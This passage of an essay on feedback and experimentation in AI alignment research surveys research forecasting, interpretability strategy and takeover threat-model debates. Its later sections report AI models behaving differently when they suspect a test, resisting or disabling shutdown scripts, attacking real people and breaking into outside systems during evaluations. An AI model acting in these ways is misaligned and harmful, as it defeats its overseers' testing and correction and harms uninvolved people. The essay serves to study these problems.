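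Some of the drop probably reflects a stricter standard for finished papers. But the human ideas faced the same standard, so it can't easily explain why the AI ideas fell further. The results are also weak evidence about ideas from current models, or about research that needs more than new prompts.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 experts in language processing for a simpler judgement. The experts compared two ideas from the same paper, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules, and predicted which did better on most of the paper's tests. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Taking only the best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards, raised this to 60%.

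Those experts did not share a reliable intuition either. They agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but five people answering by coin toss would agree with their majority about 69% of the time. Still, 45 pairs is a small sample, and the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The pairs were also deliberately chosen to be difficult, and each judgement took only about nine minutes. Experts may be much better at rejecting hopeless ideas than at choosing between two that somebody thought worth testing.

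Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 64.4% of the experts' pairs right and 77% of a full set of 1,585. With the search but without the training, it scored about 52%. The trained system got 63.6% right on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, which took researchers about 103 hours each to carry out. Random guessing would do that well about one time in twelve, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that the skill extends to new work.

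*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that, after training, cheaper models can match or beat leading ones at such forecasts. The researchers had not yet measured how much the forecasts help people choose what to work on. A forecast could help someone decide which idea to test first, but at these accuracies they still have to run the test.

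### How practice has changed

When Chan reviewed his own post in December 2024, he thought its core idea had held up but no longer actively recommended it, because the field had changed and other people had published the same advice. He had written it after talking to newcomers in 2022, some of them from MATS, a programme that pairs people entering alignment research with mentors. ChatGPT was then a month old, and people thought about alignment in more conceptual terms. By 2024 many of those conceptual questions had become testable. Many researchers were measuring models' dangerous capabilities, where testing an idea can be as easy as pasting a prompt into a chat window. Anthropic had also become a central employer, and junior researchers knew that it wanted people who could produce results quickly.

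This is one insider's impression, not a count of projects. Chan also said he would now add a fifth reason for early tests: most researchers need small, concrete results to stay motivated.

Neel Nanda mentors MATS researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. He gives similar advice in a guide he updated in September 2025. He tells beginners to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. If they have learned nothing in two hours, he suggests they try another approach. He advises learning the skills with the fastest feedback first and leaving slower ones, such as choosing good problems, for later. He also warns that feeling convinced of a hypothesis doesn't make it true.

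Researchers have since begun to automate the tests. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system that turns hundreds of model-generated ideas into code, runs them in parallel and returns the results. With two Claude 4.5 models, it ran over 90% of the ideas on one problem, the initial training of a language model, though that figure doesn't show how many of the ideas helped. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that earlier research agents could also generate and carry out ideas, but that their builders had not studied how to learn from the results.

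In other sciences, testing is becoming the slow part of research. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also treats how to check the many ideas AI is expected to generate as the most urgent question for science funders.

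Checking AI output takes up some of the time that AI saves. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that, among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The work involved varies by field. Formal rules can establish whether a proof is correct, but testing a predicted protein function requires a laboratory and a living system. Most alignment experiments run on computers, so checking slows them more than physical laboratory delays do.

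## When early experiments mislead

Scott Emmons warned that success on a toy example may not carry over to a real problem. Other alignment researchers have gone further, arguing that prioritizing quick feedback can harm the field.

### Before anyone knows what to test

Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, has proposed that people train their reasoning on exercises that quickly show whether they are improving. One commenter replied that this suits engineering but not early science. A feedback loop needs a target, a way to measure the distance to it, and a way to get closer. An engineer designing a bridge has all three, but a scientist in a new field often has no target because nobody has asked the right question yet.

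The commenter's example was Charles Darwin, who boarded the *Beagle* believing, like nearly all naturalists then, that species had separate origins and never changed. Darwin got feedback by trying to predict which rock formations he would find before he reached them, and this may have made him a better observer. But the commenter couldn't see what feedback would have led Darwin to ask whether species change, a question that was, in Salvatier's terms, outside his frame.

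Early science can also involve years of confusion, which makes the work hard to explain to colleagues or funders. The commenter feared that demanding quick results pushes people to leave what confuses them for the nearest question with a definite answer. Alignment seemed to the commenter to be at this stage, since researchers don't agree on precise meanings for words such as intelligence, agency and deception.

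Darwin's case is less clear-cut than this, because a routine check helped to change his mind. In early 1837, after the voyage, the ornithologist John Gould examined his Galápagos birds and told him that some he had taken for varieties were separate species. Darwin began his first notebook on how species change that summer. Gould was correcting how Darwin had labeled some birds, not testing a theory of evolution, and Darwin had to see for himself why the correction mattered.

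Raemon replied that his proposal was about training people, and agreed that nobody should choose research projects just for their good feedback. But he thought researchers were already drifting from the harder problems towards machine learning experiments with clear results, because such work is easier to defend as real. The usual alternative was to follow one's curiosity for months or years and hope to have good taste. He wanted people to get better at inventing ways to get feedback on vague problems without losing what made those problems important. He would count the project as a failure if six months of work produced nothing much better than the physics puzzles he had started with.

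Another commenter suspected that alignment research had suffered more from focusing on feedback than from neglecting it. The people this commenter had seen focus on feedback mostly worked on trivial problems, such as simple video games. But the commenter conceded that Michael Faraday was a counterexample, because he got excellent feedback from his experiments and was also excellent at finding the next question. Darwin and Faraday are famous because they succeeded, so their examples can't show how often either way of working fails.

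### When measurable work replaces important work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has reorganized its research to get better feedback. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., 2025) says the team used to try to reverse-engineer neural networks, which means working out completely how they compute their answers. The team now chooses a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, which it calls a North Star. It measures progress with a proxy task, something measurable that stands in for a goal nobody can measure yet. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

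The team still lets people explore out of curiosity, but aims to check after two weeks whether they have found anything that helps with an objective task. It also tries the simplest methods first, such as rewording a prompt or reading a model's written reasoning.

The team made the change partly because progress on reverse-engineering was disappointing, and partly because newer models do things worth studying that earlier models hardly did, such as deceiving people or gaming their training. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it especially values quick results because it takes seriously the chance that advanced AI will arrive in two to five years.

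The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows what it thinks went wrong. These tools split the activity inside a model into many simpler parts, with only a few active at once, in the hope that each part will match a concept people can recognise. The team scored the tools on how accurately the parts could rebuild the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda says he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024.

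The team learned more once it put the tools to use. It had predicted that detectors built from these parts would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary detectors, but this was mostly false. The tools were good, however, at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model can recall facts about a person or place mentioned in its input. The rebuilding score had given the team quick, numerical feedback all along, but it was unclear how that score related to the team's goal.

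The team's favourite success comes from Anthropic. In its alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic measured how the model's internal activity differed between a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted that difference from the model's activity as it worked, it behaved badly in roughly 8% of cases.

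That figure may not be the model's true rate. The subtraction might have removed something besides the model's suspicion and so caused bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt this happened, but they say it is important to check. They also warn that researchers can succeed at a proxy task by exploiting its quirks. A lie detector that catches only a model openly planning to lie could pass a test made of such cases and still miss serious deception.

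The Sonnet result also gives some support to people who prefer to follow their curiosity. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. The work on Sonnet began when his team wondered what would happen if they made the model think people were really using it. In another project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a pattern of activity linked to the model's role as an assistant. Nanda and colleagues think Lindsey's team can explore like this successfully because it has good judgement and early access to new models, where much is left to discover. They don't expect most of their readers to have those advantages.

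A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people need better ways to inspect what happens inside them.

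In the comments on the DeepMind post, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing problems by their expected payoff. He argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin would have struggled to make theirs if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. He also complained that most of the field no longer tries to solve alignment, and that much of its work is meant to persuade politicians instead. He preferred the DeepMind approach to that work, but feared it could drift in the same direction. Research on stopping models from acting differently in tests could help people fix the models, or it could only supply evidence that they are dangerous.

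Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that many people think modest improvements can greatly reduce the risk, and that most progress in the world comes from them. For instance, monitoring a model's written reasoning might prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand. Ngo thought this meant relying on luck. He wanted more scientific work that could explain something fundamental about intelligence and show in advance whether a method would succeed.

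Ngo and Shah disagree about whether work without a deep theory can be expected to help. Shah accepts at least a 10% chance that any given part of the field will make things worse, but still expects the benefits to outweigh the harm. Ngo doesn't know whether much of this work is good or bad on balance. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 50%, so he isn't saying that only a deep theory can prevent it. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that created the danger.

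Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some researchers to do it. But they think too many interpretability researchers already do, because they enjoy it. Raemon had the opposite impression of alignment research, that people were leaving open-ended problems for work with clear feedback. Both may be right about the people they know, but neither gives figures for how many researchers do each kind of work.

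### When the failure comes too late

Feedback helps only if people survive the failure and can try again. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if engineers can solve alignment by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, humanity probably survives anyway. The futures in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones where this process fails, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those.

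Early experiments can mislead when a problem stays hidden, so nobody knows there is anything to fix. Salvatier describes a similar problem in building stairs, but the stakes are lower there, and the builder at least finds out that the stairs are crooked.

Some made-up numbers show where Wentworth's argument is strong and where it needs more support. Suppose trial and error works with probability 70% and then leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe, while in the other 30% of cases the chance is 80%. The total risk is

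0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.275

and 0.24 of this, or 87%, comes from futures where trial and error fails. But suppose a year's work could halve the risk in the easier futures. That would remove 0.0175 of the total, while cutting the risk in the harder futures by 5% would remove only 0.012. Work on the harder futures comes out ahead only if it can cut their risk by more than about 7%.

So it matters how much anyone can achieve without trial and error, and experience in other technical fields suggests that it is hard to make progress that way. Some readers of Wentworth's argument also objected that feedback comes in degrees, and that researchers can often restate a problem so that they can test parts of it.

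Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related argument in 2023. He wrote that people will eventually use an AI system capable of seizing power, and that the theory that convinced them it was safe will have to work on the first attempt. He compared this to testing a future dictator by giving him pretend power over a town. The future dictator may behave well because the townspeople can still stop him, so the test reveals little about what he will do once he commands an army.

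Soares also pointed to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions across a wide range of cases. It is still good enough to put a satellite into orbit, but it would fail for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. He thinks researchers are nowhere near having a theory of AI as good as Newton's theory of motion, and he would prefer that the world stop building such systems.

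Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts that the first critical attempt has to work but thinks people can learn something from earlier experiments and failures. Soares also allows for experiments, but he worries that applying their results to the dangerous case requires a theory that nobody can fully test until that case arrives. Intermediate tests would make the last step smaller, but it would still be a step into conditions nobody had tried.

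*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later reply to Wentworth, considers a more hopeful case, in which a fairly powerful AI system already accepts correction in situations like those it trained on. It asks whether careful iteration could make the system accept correction everywhere, but still argues that trying to build a superintelligence that way would be reckless and would probably fail.

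Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies the risk of an AI takeover, made the strongest general case for experiments. In 2022 she put her probability of doom from AI at about 25%. She expected experiments to account for the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce takeover risk, and for most of the credit. She was sceptical of most alignment theory she had seen. The main exception was the work of the Alignment Research Center, which her husband had founded, and she acknowledged that this was a large conflict of interest.

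Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He thought that the experimental alignment research of the previous five years had mostly made AI more capable and had contributed almost nothing to alignment, apart from work on making models easier to inspect. He also pointed out that researchers had first identified the problem through theory. Cotra replied that early experiments could be valuable without giving outsiders any new insight. For example, if AI systems will eventually check each other's work for dangerous mistakes, laboratories need years of practice at setting this up. Much of what they learn will be tacit knowledge, like what Collins's laser builders could learn only by visiting a working laser.

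Cotra was optimistic about experiments on solutions. But she found it hard to name a realistic experiment that would greatly change her mind about whether the danger was real, because the models of 2022 weren't creative enough or aware enough of their own situation. Newer models are less limited in these ways. Nanda and colleagues note that researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently in tests, but had seen little of this before 2025. Researchers can now study this behavior directly, but it also makes other experiments harder to trust.

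### When the model suspects a test

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if a model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. Developers also can't count on catching the problem after release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, judging by the institute's pre-release tests of models.

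Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which an investigator examined the internal activity behind each transcript and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the suspicion's effect on the model's behaviour.

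The missing estimate could matter a lot. Suppose an audit found no bad behaviour, but suspicion had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts. If the auditors didn't know what the model would otherwise have chosen, they could say only that its rate of bad behaviour without suspicion was between 0% and 43%.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated doesn't always make a model behave better. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found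 similar results in models from other companies.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks its surroundings are simulated. This is a good reason to keep running such tests, but the advice applies only when a model fails one. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the evaluation.

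Salvatier's premise leads to the same difficulty even when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. If nearly every task contains details that people miss, so does building a test. A model can behave well in every condition its testers thought to try and badly in others, just as a spirit thermometer can be right at the two points where it was calibrated and wrong in between.

An unnoticed detail can also make a model look worse than it is. Nanda and colleagues studied a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Its written reasoning suggested instead that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Once the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else,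 it always complied. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification, so confusing instructions may not explain every case.

Missing a detail did more damage in the tests described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In four cases they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July 2026. In August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator, staff came across transcripts the search had missed from other tests with internet access, and found a fourth case from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million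 transcripts and found no other cases as serious.
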